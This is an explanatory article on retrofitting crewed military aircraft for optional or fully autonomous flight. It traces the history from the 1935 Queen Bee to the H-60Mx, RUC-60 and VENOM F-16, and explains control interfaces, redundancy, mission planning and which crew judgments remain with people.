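# Retrofitting autonomy onto crewed military aircraft, and where human judgment remains

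## What it means to convert a crewed aircraft

On 19 March 2026 the US Army took delivery of the H-60Mx, an experimental Black Hawk transport helicopter, at Fort Eustis in Virginia, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA’s Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026). Pilots can fly it from the cockpit. It can also fly a mission by itself, or with a remote crew supervising from a ground station, as the Army explained in JBSA News' *Army Aviation takes major leap with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026). The Army has one such helicopter and treats it as the testbed for a kit that could go into every Black Hawk it owns.

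A conversion, or retrofit, changes an existing crewed aircraft so that a computer or a remote operator can fly it. If the aircraft keeps a working cockpit, it becomes an optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with a pilot at the controls or with nobody aboard. The US civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses the term more narrowly. Its *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017) lets someone at a remote station control an optionally piloted aircraft but requires the pilot in command to stay aboard. An aircraft that will also fly empty is labeled "OPA/UAS". An aircraft counts as unmanned only when nobody on board could intervene. The FAA therefore still considers a helicopter that flies itself with two pilots aboard to be manned, so a company's announcement of an autonomous flight does not necessarily mean the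 aircraft was unmanned.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine publication since archived, defines a remotely piloted aircraft roughly as one that carries no human operator and is flown by a pilot somewhere else. British forces adopted the term in 2011 to stress that people take part in every critical decision of a mission. NATO's definition adds that the remote pilot must have the same training and certification as the pilot of a manned aircraft. The term describes who does the flying, so it fits a converted bomber as well as a purpose-built drone such as the Reaper, which Royal Air Force crews have flown from bases in Nevada and Lincolnshire. Unlike the Reaper, a converted aircraft has a cockpit, and the rest of the machine still reflects what its designers expected somebody in that cockpit to do.

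### What the crew does

A military crew has at least seven jobs, and does several of them at once:

- steering: holding height, speed and attitude, taking off, hovering, landing;
- navigating: knowing where the aircraft is and choosing a route that the fuel allows;
- avoiding obstacles and other aircraft;
- talking to air traffic controllers;
- managing the engines and other systems, and dealing with faults;
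- judging the mission: whether to set out, press on, turn back, or land on this particular field;
- deciding whether to use weapons, on aircraft that carry them.

Any conversion can be analyzed by asking who or what now does each job the crew used to do. Some jobs go to software, and some go to another person, such as an operator on the ground. Others are done in advance, when a planner draws a route or an engineer sets a limit that will constrain the aircraft months later. Sometimes a job is removed from the cockpit without being clearly reassigned.

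Software has advanced furthest on the first entries on the list, whose goals an engineer can write down as numbers. It has also made some progress on the fifth. In 2022 a Black Hawk flew with nobody aboard, and DARPA (2026), the Pentagon research agency that funded the work, reports that the system handled everything from pre-flight checks to landing, including simulated system failures. Somebody had to think of those failures beforehand, so they are an easier test than the unexpected ones an old helicopter may have.

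The later entries are harder to classify. The Army argues that automation in the H-60Mx frees the crew to manage the mission, and Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) makes the same argument for MATRIX, the flight software that its subsidiary Sikorsky installed. That argument applies only while a crew is aboard. Both organisations also want the helicopter to fly with no one aboard, and then someone or something else has to make the judgments about the mission as well as do the flying.

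### Remote control, automation and autonomy

The RUC-60 is another converted Black Hawk, an older UH-60L that Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, has modified to fly with or without a pilot. AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy’s RUC-60 Black Hawk Avoids Obstacles in Autonomous Test* (2026) describes a series of missions it flew from Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November 2026.

Remote control means that a person outside the aircraft commands it over a data link. In the strict sense, that person steers the aircraft. The operators at Tullahoma used remote control in a looser sense when they ordered the helicopter, then more than 45 nautical miles away, to hold position and left the flying to the software.

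An automated system follows rules fixed in advance, so a person who knows the rules can predict what it will do. The RUC-60 followed the terrain at 300 feet above the ground, and keeping a set height is one of the UK Ministry of Defence's examples of an automated function. The ministry defines an autonomous system much more strictly, as one that can understand a higher-level intention and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, though its individual actions may not be. The closest the helicopter came to this at Tullahoma was in avoiding obstacles. It used a long-range lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect hazards ahead and changed course around them. The helicopter also assessed unprepared landing sites for slopes. It is doubtful that British officers would have called any of this autonomous. The ministry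 warned its staff that manufacturers often apply the word to systems that UK forces would class as automated, and told them to check each time what the speaker meant. The advice holds for most of the aircraft in this field, whose makers use "autonomous" freely.

A human is in the loop when they must approve an action before it happens, and on the loop when they watch the action and can stop it. The Tullahoma operators planned and launched each mission, so they were in the loop for the decision to go. They were on the loop during the flight, when they monitored the helicopter but nobody approved each turn around an obstacle. Two safety pilots also sat aboard to watch the software, and the company's Samuel Dinnar told AIN that they never had to intervene. Because people can be in the loop for one action and on it for the next during the same flight, saying that an aircraft "has a human in the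 loop" means little without specifying the action. This matters most for weapons, where governments and critics argue over what would count as meaningful human control.

The two pilots were also responsible for communicating with air traffic control, so people in the cockpit still did at least one of the crew's seven jobs that day. Near Earth expects to fly the RUC-60 with no pilot aboard in late 2027 or 2028, and by then it will need another way to communicate with controllers.

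### Conversions since 1935

Armed forces first adapted crewed aircraft to fly without pilots so they could use them as gunnery targets. In 1933 the British Air Ministry, wanting better anti-aircraft gunnery, asked for a radio-controlled target that could operate from land or sea. De Havilland built the Queen Bee, which combined the engine, wings and tailplane of the Tiger Moth, a training biplane, with the wooden fuselage of the Moth Major, which was cheaper and would float, according to the de Havilland Aircraft Museum's *de Havilland DH82B Queen Bee*. The Queen Bee was a newly built version of a crewed design, not a rebuilt old aircraft, but later conversions repeated its arrangement. A pilot could still fly from the front seat, and the rear cockpit held the radio equipment and compressed-air servos that moved the rudder and elevator.

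The Queen Bee flew with a pilot in January 1935 and, later that year, flew from take-off to touchdown without one (Haynes, 2002). De Havilland and a second builder made around 400. Haynes's *Queen Bee* also reprints a midshipman's diary from the cruiser HMAS *Australia*, which launched Queen Bees off Egypt in early 1936 with a dummy in the front seat. In late February, one ran away from its controllers and came down undamaged 56 miles away. Two weeks later, another went out of control after eight runs and crashed. The controllers steered by radio from the ship, so when they lost control, nobody was in the aircraft to decide where it should go.

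In 1944, the US Army Air Forces' project Aphrodite and the Navy's Anvil converted worn-out four-engined bombers into weapons, as Walter Boyne describes in *The Remote Control Bombers* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010). They stripped the bombers, packed each with about 20,000 pounds of explosive and aimed them at hardened German targets. A pilot and a flight engineer still had to take off, hand the bomber over at 2,000 feet to a controller in a "mother ship" flying nearby, and bail out. Two television cameras showed the controller the ground and the instrument panel, which suggests how much of the crew's work was visual.

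The first mission, on 4 August, failed, and so did the next eighteen attacks. On 12 August a Navy bomber blew up just after completing its first turn under remote control, killing its crew, Lieutenant Wilford Willy and Lieutenant Joseph Kennedy Jr., the elder brother of the future president. Boyne thinks the controls Kennedy worked while preparing to bail out probably set off the charge somehow, which would mean the danger lay in the handover from crew to remote control.

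Two years later, at the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, B-17 drones with nobody aboard collected samples from inside the mushroom clouds. The first entered the cloud eight minutes after the first explosion, whereas no crewed aircraft flew over the centre of the blast for four hours. Smithsonian magazine's *Were drones used in the Bikini bomb tests?* quotes the official report, which called the operation the first in which take-off, flight and landing took place with no one aboard. The Queen Bee had done this eleven years earlier, so the claim holds only for aircraft the size of a B-17. On the practice flights, a safety pilot rode in every drone. One kept a B-17 from crashing on take-off, and when a corroded antenna snapped on another flight, the drone survived only because there was a pilot aboard to land it. In the 1950s, B-17 drones designated QB-17 served as missile targets.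 The missiles carried no warheads, so controllers could bring a damaged drone home for repair and reuse.

In the same years, the Air Force had a more ambitious plan, Project Brass Ring, to turn the B-47 jet bomber into a remotely operated carrier for hydrogen bombs, as Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and atomic bombs* notes. The use of converted aircraft as targets lasted longer. Retired jet fighters followed the bombers into that role, among them the F-4 Phantom, which served as the QF-4 at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for almost twenty years. *Final Tyndall QF-4 takes off* (Echols, 2015) reported that on the last QF-4 mission there, in May 2015, pilots destroyed two of the aircraft about half an hour after takeoff. The QF-4's successor, the QF-16, flies with a pilot for training and without one when the missiles are live. A target needs steering and navigation but little judgment,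 because it is meant to be shot down.

A cargo aircraft has to reach its destination and land, possibly at an unprepared site. Converting one therefore means replacing more of the crew's seven jobs, and much of the present effort goes into such conversions. The US Marine Corps flew the K-MAX, a converted cargo helicopter, in Afghanistan from 2011. Airbus and its partners are now testing an uncrewed version of the Army's UH-72 light helicopter. In October 2026 they completed a seventh round of flights, in which they controlled it from separate locations, according to Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). The H-60Mx and the RUC-60 are part of the same line of work. The US Air Force instead uses its conversions, the X-62A (a modified two-seat F-16) and the F-16s of its VENOM programme, to test software that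 might one day be used in combat.

### Why convert, and why not

The oldest reason to convert a crewed aircraft is to save money. Aphrodite used bombers that were no longer fit for ordinary combat, and the Army now says in JBSA News that a kit for existing aircraft will greatly reduce the time and cost of fielding autonomy. The Army has not given a price for a converted helicopter, but some development costs are public. It gave Near Earth a $15 million contract in April 2025 to develop its kits, and DARPA gave Sikorsky $6 million in 2024 to put MATRIX on the H-60Mx and begin testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Army receives first optionally-piloted Black Hawk helicopter*. There is some reason for caution about the final cost, because the DARPA programme began with the idea of a removable kit, but the H-60Mx also needed its mechanical controls replaced with fly-by-wire ones, in which a computer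 turns the pilot's inputs into electrical commands.

Sanjiv Singh, Near Earth's chief executive, says that more than 700 of the Army's UH-60Ls will retire in the next few years and that each could move up to 90,000 pounds of cargo a day. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company is designing for loads of up to 8,000 pounds, so Singh's figure implies more than eleven full loads a day and looks like a maximum rather than a forecast. The Army also has 215 UH-72A training helicopters whose future is undecided. Aviation Week's *Four Options Emerge For U.S. Army UH-72A Trainer Future* lists autonomous conversion among the possibilities, for strike missions as well as logistics. Because the Army already owns these aircraft, it also has mechanics who know them and a stock of spare parts.

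Singh says the company's main purpose is to deliver supplies "without putting aircrews in harm's way". Bikini is the clearest precedent, because the only other choices there were to send people through a radioactive cloud or go without the early samples.

The last reason is that a cockpit lets a pilot ride along while the software is still unproven. A drone without a seat has no one aboard to take over, even on its first flight. The snapped antenna of 1946 shows how useful a person aboard can be, and the Tullahoma flights relied on the same precaution eighty years later. This advantage and the previous one cannot both apply to the same flight, because a safety pilot who is there to protect the aircraft takes on the risk that the conversion is supposed to remove.

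A disadvantage of conversion is that the aircraft still carries seats, windows, instruments and hand controls, which use weight and space that could have gone to fuel or cargo. The QF-16, for example, keeps an ejection seat for an optional safety pilot. Sikorsky also has an alternative, the S-70UAS U-Hawk, a Black Hawk with cargo doors in place of the cockpit. This frees the space but leaves no room for a pilot on board.

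Removing the seats from a crewed aircraft is easier than removing the assumption that someone is aboard. Its designers relied on a crew who would notice an odd vibration, smell smoke, or doubt a gauge reading. The rules of the air also depend on a crew, because pilots keep clear of other traffic by looking out, a practice known as "see and avoid". The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged that a remote pilot cannot comply with it when the aircraft is out of sight. In 2017 none of Britain's uncrewed aircraft had sensors that could replace the pilot's lookout, so beyond their operators' sight they had to fly in blocks of airspace closed to most other traffic.

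## How a computer is connected to the controls

Software has to be able to move the aircraft before it can do any of the crew's jobs. In a helicopter, the cyclic stick between the pilot's knees tilts the main rotor to move the helicopter forwards, backwards or sideways. The collective, a lever beside the seat, changes the angle of all the main blades together, which changes the lift. The pedals change the thrust of the tail rotor, which points the nose. In a standard Black Hawk, mechanical linkages run from these controls to hydraulic actuators, which supply the force that moves the blades. A light aeroplane is simpler, with cables running from the yoke and pedals to the control surfaces.

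Engineers can connect a computer at different points along this path. They can put a machine at the pilot's end to push the stick or lever as a hand would. They can replace the linkages with fly-by-wire, which carries both the pilot's and the software's commands as electrical signals. If the aircraft already has flight computers, they can feed new commands into those. The choice affects how long the conversion takes, what happens when a part fails, and whether a pilot who disagrees with the software can override it by pulling harder on the controls.

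### Moving the pilot's own controls

The most literal way to replace a pilot is to put a robot in the pilot's place. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and DZYNE Technologies, a Californian company, built one for light aircraft and named it ROBOpilot. According to Edwards AFB's *Air Force Research Laboratory successfully conducts first flight of ROBOpilot*, installers replace the pilot's seat with a frame that holds actuators, cameras, electronics, a power supply and a robotic arm. The computer works out what the aircraft is doing from its own GPS and inertial sensors and from the dashboard gauges, which it reads by camera. To bank left, it commands the mechanism that grips the yoke to turn it, and the aircraft's own cables move the ailerons. Nothing beyond the yoke has changed, so the owner can remove the frame, put the seat back and fly the aircraft as before.

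ROBOpilot first flew on 9 August 2019, for two hours, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. On 22 August it had an accident while landing. Two months later Marc Owens, the programme manager, told Inside Defense that his team had found the root cause and would fly again the following March. The robot returned to the air on 24 September 2020 (AFRL, *ROBOpilot Unmanned Air Platform returns to flight*). Owens said in Janes (2020) that it performed take-offs, level flight, turns, mock landings at altitude and real landings, all well within what a Cessna 206 can do.

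DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a similar device in mind when it started the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), the programme that later produced the H-60Mx. DARPA (2015) described a "tailorable, drop-in, removable kit" that would automate existing aircraft and reduce the crew they needed. It gave contracts to Aurora Flight Sciences, Lockheed Martin and Sikorsky. Aurora built a robot that fits in the copilot's place. Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* describes how, in a Boeing 737 simulator, the robot's arm turned dials and flipped switches while a camera on the arm checked that each setting was correct. The robot left the steering to the airliner's autopilot, but in some other aircraft it gripped the yoke. DARPA gave Aurora 30 days to adapt the robot to a new type of aircraft. Adapting it to another aircraft of the same model would then take less than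 a day if the cockpits were identical.

The RUC-60 also works through the pilot's controls, but it uses servos instead of a robot. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy, Honeywell Advance Unmanned Black Hawk for Contested Logistics* lists the companies involved. Near Earth supplies the autonomy software, Captain. Honeywell provides its Anthem avionics, navigation equipment and satellite communications, and XP Services, in Tullahoma, modifies the airframe. Moog makes the part that moves the controls, the Genesys GRC 4000, a commercial autopilot it also sells for crewed Black Hawks. Like many helicopter autopilots, the GRC 4000 controls pitch, roll and yaw. It also controls the collective, so it can make the helicopter hover, climb vertically and land.

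To make the helicopter climb, Captain sends a command to the autopilot's flight control computer, which calculates how far to raise the collective. A servo raises it, the original linkage carries the movement to the hydraulics, and the hydraulics increase the angle of the blades. The UH-60L also has a factory-fitted analog stabiliser, which makes small corrections to keep the helicopter steady. Moog leaves this in place, adds a digital stabiliser in parallel, and builds an interface between the old electronics and the new computer, according to AIN's *Black Hawk Helicopters Get 4th Axis Autopilot Upgrade* (2025). Autonomy Global's *Near Earth Autonomy and Team Fly Uncrewed Logistics Black Hawks* (2026) reports that Near Earth and Moog used this autopilot in July 2025 to fly a UH-60 from take-off to landing with no pilot touching the stick.

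The way the servos join the linkage determines whether a safety pilot can feel their movements through the controls. A series actuator sits within the linkage and changes its length, so the rotor responds but the stick stays still. According to a U.S. Navy description of one helicopter's stabiliser, the pilot cannot detect the stabiliser's inputs in the cyclic, collective or pedals. A parallel actuator also moves the pilot's control. AeroExpo lists the GRC 3000, a sister model of Moog's GRC 4000 autopilot, as having only parallel actuators with full authority, meaning they can move a control through its whole range. If the GRC 4000 has the same arrangement, the RUC-60's safety pilots can rest a hand on the stick and feel what the software is doing.

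The autopilot, Moog's GRC 4000, is a commercial product, so Near Earth did not have to invent this part of the conversion. In July 2026 the FAA approved the autopilot for the UH-60A and A+ (Lynch, 2026, *Moog Receives FAA Nod for Autopilot on Black Hawk Helicopters*). Moog plans to extend the approval to the UH-60L, the RUC-60's model, which it does not yet cover.

### Replacing the mechanical controls

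The H-60Mx came out of ALIAS, but its flight controls are very different from the removable kit that DARPA first described. Sikorsky developed them on an older Black Hawk, a UH-60A, which first flew with fly-by-wire in May 2019. This was the first Sikorsky retrofit kit to remove an aircraft's mechanical flight controls completely, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Flies Black Hawk with Optionally Piloted Vehicle Technology* (2019). In 2020 Sikorsky supplied the hardware and engineering to convert an Army UH-60M in the same way, according to The War Zone's *Experimental Fly-By-Wire UH-60M Black Hawk To Become Autonomy Testbed*. That helicopter became the H-60Mx when Sikorsky and the Army added MATRIX in 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite on U.S. Army’s UH‑60MX* (2026) describes it as mirroring the UH-60A, so public information about the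 UH-60A's hardware is probably a good guide to the H-60Mx's.

MATRIX combines software with the hardware it needs to sense its surroundings and fly. Its mission manager plans the flight, and if the route bends to the right, MATRIX commands a roll to the right. A flight control computer receives the command and sends an electrical signal to an electromechanical actuator. According to Collins Aerospace (2019), which developed this equipment with Sikorsky, the actuators replace a system of rods and pulleys but leave the hydraulics unchanged. The hydraulics still tilt the rotor, and keeping them saves money because nobody has to qualify them again.

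A pilot's command now reaches the rotor through the same computer and actuators. This is the main attraction of fly-by-wire for anyone who wants to automate a helicopter, because controls that respond to electrical signals work in much the same way whether a pilot or a program produced the signal. Dan Tenney, a Lockheed Martin vice president, said that removing the linkages let the company add autonomy without changing the aircraft's whole structure. Fly-by-wire also makes the helicopter more stable and easier for pilots to handle, particularly in poor visibility, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026).

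MATRIX keeps some of the original idea of a portable kit. By early 2022, the ALIAS systems built on it had flown on nine military and commercial aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022). The software moves between aircraft types fairly easily, but engineers have to rebuild the connection to the controls for each one. Returning the H-60Mx to its original state would require putting the rods and pulleys back.

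The kit the Army received also includes a software development kit, which other companies can use to add programs and sensors, so the Army does not have to buy every improvement from Sikorsky. The Army's announcement does not specify whether an outside program may request a turn or may only supply information, such as the position of a power line. This question did not arise when Sikorsky wrote all the software. The War Zone reports that the Army's development command, which owns the helicopter, plans to try out different sensors and write standards for connecting them to MATRIX and the fly-by-wire system. Those standards could determine, long before a given flight, how much the maker of an add-on can influence what the helicopter does.

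The H-60Mx is the testbed for a fleet-wide kit that has its own Army programme, the Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler (SAFE), which also covers future aircraft. On delivery, the H-60Mx was the first Black Hawk in the Army's fleet with full fly-by-wire controls, and the rest of the fleet still has mechanical ones. A universal kit must therefore either include fly-by-wire hardware, which adds expense and time for each helicopter, or drive the old linkages with servos, as the RUC-60 does. Sikorsky has installed MATRIX on the A, L and M models, so it at least has experience with each airframe. Lockheed Martin's *BLACK HAWK® Next* describes an upgrade package Sikorsky now offers that combines MATRIX with new digital systems. The company presents the package as support for SAFE.

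### Feeding commands to computers already aboard

The F-16 has had fly-by-wire controls since it entered service, so the Air Force had no mechanical linkages to remove when it began its VENOM programme (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). The Air Force is converting six F-16Cs, and a pilot will always be in the cockpit, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). The VENOM Autonomy Kit gives software control of the jet. DARPA (2026) says the kit has a "novel interface" with the flight controls and the mission systems, the equipment a pilot uses to find and fight other aircraft.

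When a learned agent, a control program produced by machine learning, commands a hard left turn, the kit passes the command to the jet's flight control computer. The computer then moves the control surfaces as it would if a pilot had pressed the stick to the left. An F-16 pilot sets thrust separately, by hand with a lever, so the Air Force had to add an automatic throttle. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* singles this out as a new physical change to the aircraft. Without it, the agent could have steered the jet but not controlled its speed, which would have ruled out most air combat.

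DARPA's James Valpiani said the team had automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". DARPA did not define "core software", but it presumably means the programs that fly a standard F-16 and run its equipment. The modifications did include software, according to King. Valpiani's statement suggests that the new programs run alongside the old ones and send them requests. The likely advantages are that the flight control computer pilots already rely on still sits between the agent and the control surfaces, and that engineers can swap one agent for another without retesting all of the jet's software. This approach also lets the Air Force use ordinary fleet aircraft, whereas the X-62A, on which DARPA tested earlier agents, is the only one of its kind.

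The pilot moves between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch", in DARPA's words. Joe Gagnon, an Air Force officer, said in 2024 that the pilot would also be able to start and stop specific algorithms, so the choice is apparently not all or nothing. DARPA and the Air Force have said much less about how the switch works. It might physically cut the agent's commands off from the flight control computer, or it might signal a program to ignore them. In the second case, a fault in that program could leave the agent in control after the pilot had moved the switch. Their announcements don't explain whether moving the stick also disengages the agent.

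Other companies are working to connect software further up the chain, at the flight management system. Many large military aircraft have this computer, which stores the flight plan, including where the crew will drop cargo or wait for fighters that need fuel. GE Aerospace has installed its version on more than 14,000 aircraft, including the C-130J transport and the KC-46 tanker, and is working with the software company Merlin to link it to an AI pilot. GE's Jeremy Barbour told Breaking Defense (2025) that the current plan is to keep a person aboard who can override the software. A command sent to the flight management system can be as general as a new place to drop supplies, and existing equipment works out the turns.

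### Installation effort, failures and the pilot's strength

In principle, the robot is the quickest to install and fly-by-wire the slowest. The H-60Mx received its two main changes five years apart. C4ISRNET reported that DARPA and Sikorsky had spent about $160 million on ALIAS by early 2022, though that paid for developing the technology, not just for one helicopter. The RUC-60's method falls between the two. Moog's full set of avionics, including the autopilot, costs less than $3 million, according to AIN. Installing it involves replacing the old instruments, gyros and wiring, which takes 80 pounds out of the nose, so some helicopters need steel plates to restore the balance. VENOM was not fast, even though the computers were already aboard. The first jets arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024, and King wrote that one might be ready for testing within 18 months. DARPA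 announced the first flights in July 2026, 27 months after the first jets arrived.

On a Black Hawk with Moog's autopilot, a pilot can push against the controls and feel the autopilot push back. An AIN reporter watched test pilot JD Williams move the cyclic and pedals while hovering 46 feet above the ground. The helicopter shifted, then returned to its original position and heading. To move it and keep it there, a pilot has to change the autopilot's setting or switch the autopilot off, as Williams did later in the flight. The H-60Mx has no mechanical connection between the pilot's controls and the rotor, so a pilot can't overpower the software by force. The pilot's signal has priority only if the engineers who wrote the software gave it priority. The same was already true of the F-16, which has never had a mechanical connection either. ROBOpilot occupies the pilot's seat, so a pilot can't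 resist it from there.

These differences matter when an actuator jams. A seized servo on a mechanical linkage can lock the pilot's stick with it, so designers commonly include a clutch or a weak point that gives way under a hard pull. That works only if a pilot is aboard to pull. The RUC-60 is supposed to fly with or without a pilot, so it also needs equipment that keeps working after a fault. Moog's sister autopilot has redundant computers and can continue operating after a failure. Collins went further on Sikorsky's UH-60A, with a triple-redundant system whose actuators use magnetic coupling in place of gears, ball screws and clutches, the parts that usually seize. The company calls the design "jam free", but that describes only the new actuators. The hydraulic ones beyond them can fail as they do on any Black Hawk. ROBOpilot has one robotic arm, and AFRL mentions no backup for it.

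This kind of redundancy does not protect against a wrong measurement. If all three channels of a control system receive the same false height, all three will carry out the same wrong command. AIN reports that below 200 feet, in some modes, Moog's autopilot can pitch the helicopter up and add power to keep it from flying into the ground, using only the radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. If that instrument reads too high, the autopilot may react too late. A pilot in daylight would probably notice the ground getting close, but even a pilot needs to see something. While demonstrating an automatic approach that ended in a hover and a slow descent to the runway, Williams remarked that a crew still unable to see the runway at that point would be in trouble.

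ROBOpilot reads the aircraft's gauges and also carries its own sensors, so it has two sources for some values. A human pilot who saw two instruments disagree would check them, look outside and judge which to trust, but a programmer has to decide months earlier which source the computer will trust. For VENOM, engineers used an F-16 simulator to check that the autonomy could not exceed the jet's limits or harm the pilot, whatever commands it received. That check rules out a violent response to bad data but would not catch a gentle descent towards a hill, which is one reason that test aircraft also have safety trips tied to height and distance.

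### The rest of the cockpit

A connection to the flight controls lets a computer steer the aircraft, but the computer still cannot do the crew's other physical work, such as starting engines, setting switches, resetting circuit breakers, dealing with fires and talking on the radio. VENOM largely avoids this problem by keeping a pilot aboard. On the flights that DARPA announced in July 2026, a human handled the take-off and could take control when necessary (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The same person could also reach the jet's other switches.

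Robots were the most general way to connect a computer to the controls, since a device that can flip one switch can be taught to flip another. Aurora's cameras could read gauges and detect the angle of a knob or the position of a lever, according to AIN (2017). The robot's tablet held checklists for normal and emergency operations, and the robot could help complete them. ROBOpilot also flips switches and works the brakes. But each switch has to be within the arm's reach, and the arm's speed matters in an emergency. When viewers of Aurora's 737 video complained that the robot was slow, the company replied that it had been cautious on a first attempt and that the robot could move much faster.

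Sikorsky gave its software electrical control of the systems it needed. Its Black Hawk has a cockpit switch that tells the computer whether two, one or no pilots are aboard. Before the 2022 uncrewed flight at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, a pilot turned the switch from two to zero and got out. The helicopter then started its own engines, flew for half an hour, landed and shut itself down. Afterwards, the two pilots climbed back in, returned the switch to two and taxied the helicopter down the runway themselves. People therefore still decided when the helicopter was ready to operate without them.

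Near Earth's goal is equally broad. The company's Samuel Dinnar said in March 2026 that Captain would cover every procedure from a cold start on the flight line to shutdown, but that the partners were still defining exactly which capabilities this required. Lyle Chamberlain, its chief technology officer, explained that the software has to take on the crew's whole role, "including responsibilities we often take for granted".

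When a circuit breaker cuts the power to a faulty circuit, the crew has to judge whether to reset it. Resetting it may restore a radio they need, or it may send current into damaged wiring. Fire warnings are harder to handle. They can be false, so a crew will look for smoke and check the engine instruments before shutting an engine down and firing the extinguisher. To do the same, software needs electrical control of the extinguisher and the fuel supply, and someone has to write a rule for when it should treat the warning as real. Sikorsky said in 2022 that ALIAS was meant to deal with failures of aircraft systems by itself, but neither the company nor DARPA specified whether the simulated failures in that year's uncrewed flight included a fire or a tripped breaker. Near Earth has not explained its approach to them either, so it is not publicly known who or what would make these judgments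 for an empty Black Hawk.

Radio calls are easier to hand to a person elsewhere, because an operator on the ground can speak to air traffic control through a relay. This requires a working data link, however, and Ryan reports that Near Earth is designing the RUC-60 to fly without continuous communication with its operators. Soldiers also guide helicopters into a landing zone with coloured smoke, infrared strobes and hand signals as well as by voice, and FlightGlobal describes this communication as a problem that both Sikorsky and Near Earth still have to solve. A pilot who sees a soldier waving both arms has to decide whether it means "land here" or "stay away", often based on what else is happening on the ground.

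## What the software does with a mission order

A mission manager is software that turns a goal, such as delivering cargo to a place, into a route and flight commands. On the RUC-60, the mission manager is Near Earth's Captain. The company has published little about Captain's algorithms. However, US Army engineers have described a planner that they flew on another Black Hawk in 2022 and 2023, and two of Near Earth's leaders have published a method for choosing landing sites. Captain may differ from these designs in some respects, but they show the kind of work involved in the RUC-60's flights of 19 November 2026.

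### From an order to a route

The order can be very short. In August 2025 a National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot used a handheld tablet to send Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk to a location 70 nautical miles away. He had trained for less than an hour, according to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First To Plan And Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). This is the manufacturer's own account, but it is plausible because the sergeant only had to specify where the helicopter should go, not how to fly it there.

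The Army's planner takes a destination as map coordinates. The operator can add a height and a direction of approach, which matters at an airfield with other traffic or in a strong wind. *Hierarchal Planning Demonstrated in Autonomous Flight*, by Goerzen, Takahashi and colleagues, describes how three programs divide the work. One plans the whole mission, about 30 minutes ahead. Another plans about three minutes ahead and steers around what the sensors detect. The lowest-level program plans about 30 seconds ahead and moves the controls.

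The mission-level program starts from a stored terrain map and a list of threats, which are areas someone has marked as dangerous. It divides the map into cells and gives each a risk that combines the time needed to cross it, the ground height and any threat there. Two risks A and B combine as A + B − AB, the chance that at least one of two independent mishaps happens. A standard search algorithm, A*, then finds the path with the lowest total risk, and the program passes the path's turning points down as waypoints.

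An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a crew's judgment. Suppose an ordinary cell carries a 1 percent risk and an enemy gun adds 10 percent to one cell on the direct route. That cell's risk is 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.001, or 10.9 percent. A detour through six ordinary cells carries a risk of about 6 percent, so the planner goes around. If the person who entered the gun had rated it at 3 percent, the cell's risk would be about 4 percent and the helicopter would fly straight past the gun. The software compares the routes, but whoever chose the numbers, perhaps weeks earlier, decided how much danger to accept.

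Such settings are easy to get wrong. During 97 minutes of test flights around Virginia's Shenandoah Valley, a misconfiguration made the planner minimise changes in altitude instead of avoiding high ground. In some cases it steered toward high terrain, the opposite of what a crew trying to stay hidden would do. The engineers have since corrected the setting. In 21 simulated missions, the planner worked as intended and lowered the average height above the ground by 9 percent, but the flights took 10 percent longer.

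The test pilots could also use a four-way switch to nudge the helicopter to one side of its route. Goerzen and colleagues say one use is avoiding low flight over houses. A pilot does this without being told, but the planner's three risks did not include disturbing residents.

### Terrain and obstacles

The middle program checks the route against lidar measurements, because a stored map does not show a radio mast built last month. It takes in the waypoints, the lidar ranges and the helicopter's position, makes a complete new plan every two seconds, and sends out a speed and direction every second. It makes the final decision on clearance, so a waypoint that lies inside a hill should not make the helicopter fly into it. The engineers originally let the mission-level program set heights as well, but a waypoint at the bottom of a narrow valley could make the helicopter slow down and descend for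 no reason. They therefore left height to the middle program, which had measurements of the ground.

AIN describes a company video of the RUC-60 at Tullahoma in which white dots mark lidar returns from a line of trees, a red path runs into the trees, and a green path climbs over them. Near Earth had added a longer-range lidar for the exercise. At 100 knots a helicopter covers about 50 metres a second, so each extra 500 metres of range gives it about ten more seconds to climb or turn.

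The software now chooses whether to fly over the trees or around them, a choice the pilot used to make. A human still chooses the height, which was 300 feet at Tullahoma. Flying lower would hide the helicopter better but leave less time to react.

Terrain following of this kind dates back to at least November 2012, when an Army Black Hawk flew autonomously over 23 miles of rugged Californian country at an average of 40 knots, with no prior map of the ground (Brokke, 2012, *Army Black Hawk flies autonomously over California*). It then picked a landing spot in a forest clearing and hovered 60 feet above it.

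Lidar can also miss things that a pilot would see. Water returns little or none of the laser light, so a lake can look like missing data. To compensate, the Army team enters a flat forbidden surface by hand before any flight over water more than about a kilometre wide.

### Choosing a place to land

In *Autonomous landing at unprepared sites by a full-scale helicopter*, Scherer, Chamberlain and Singh (2012) explain how to turn a cloud of lidar points into a landing decision. Singh and Chamberlain now lead Near Earth, so Captain may well use some of the same method.

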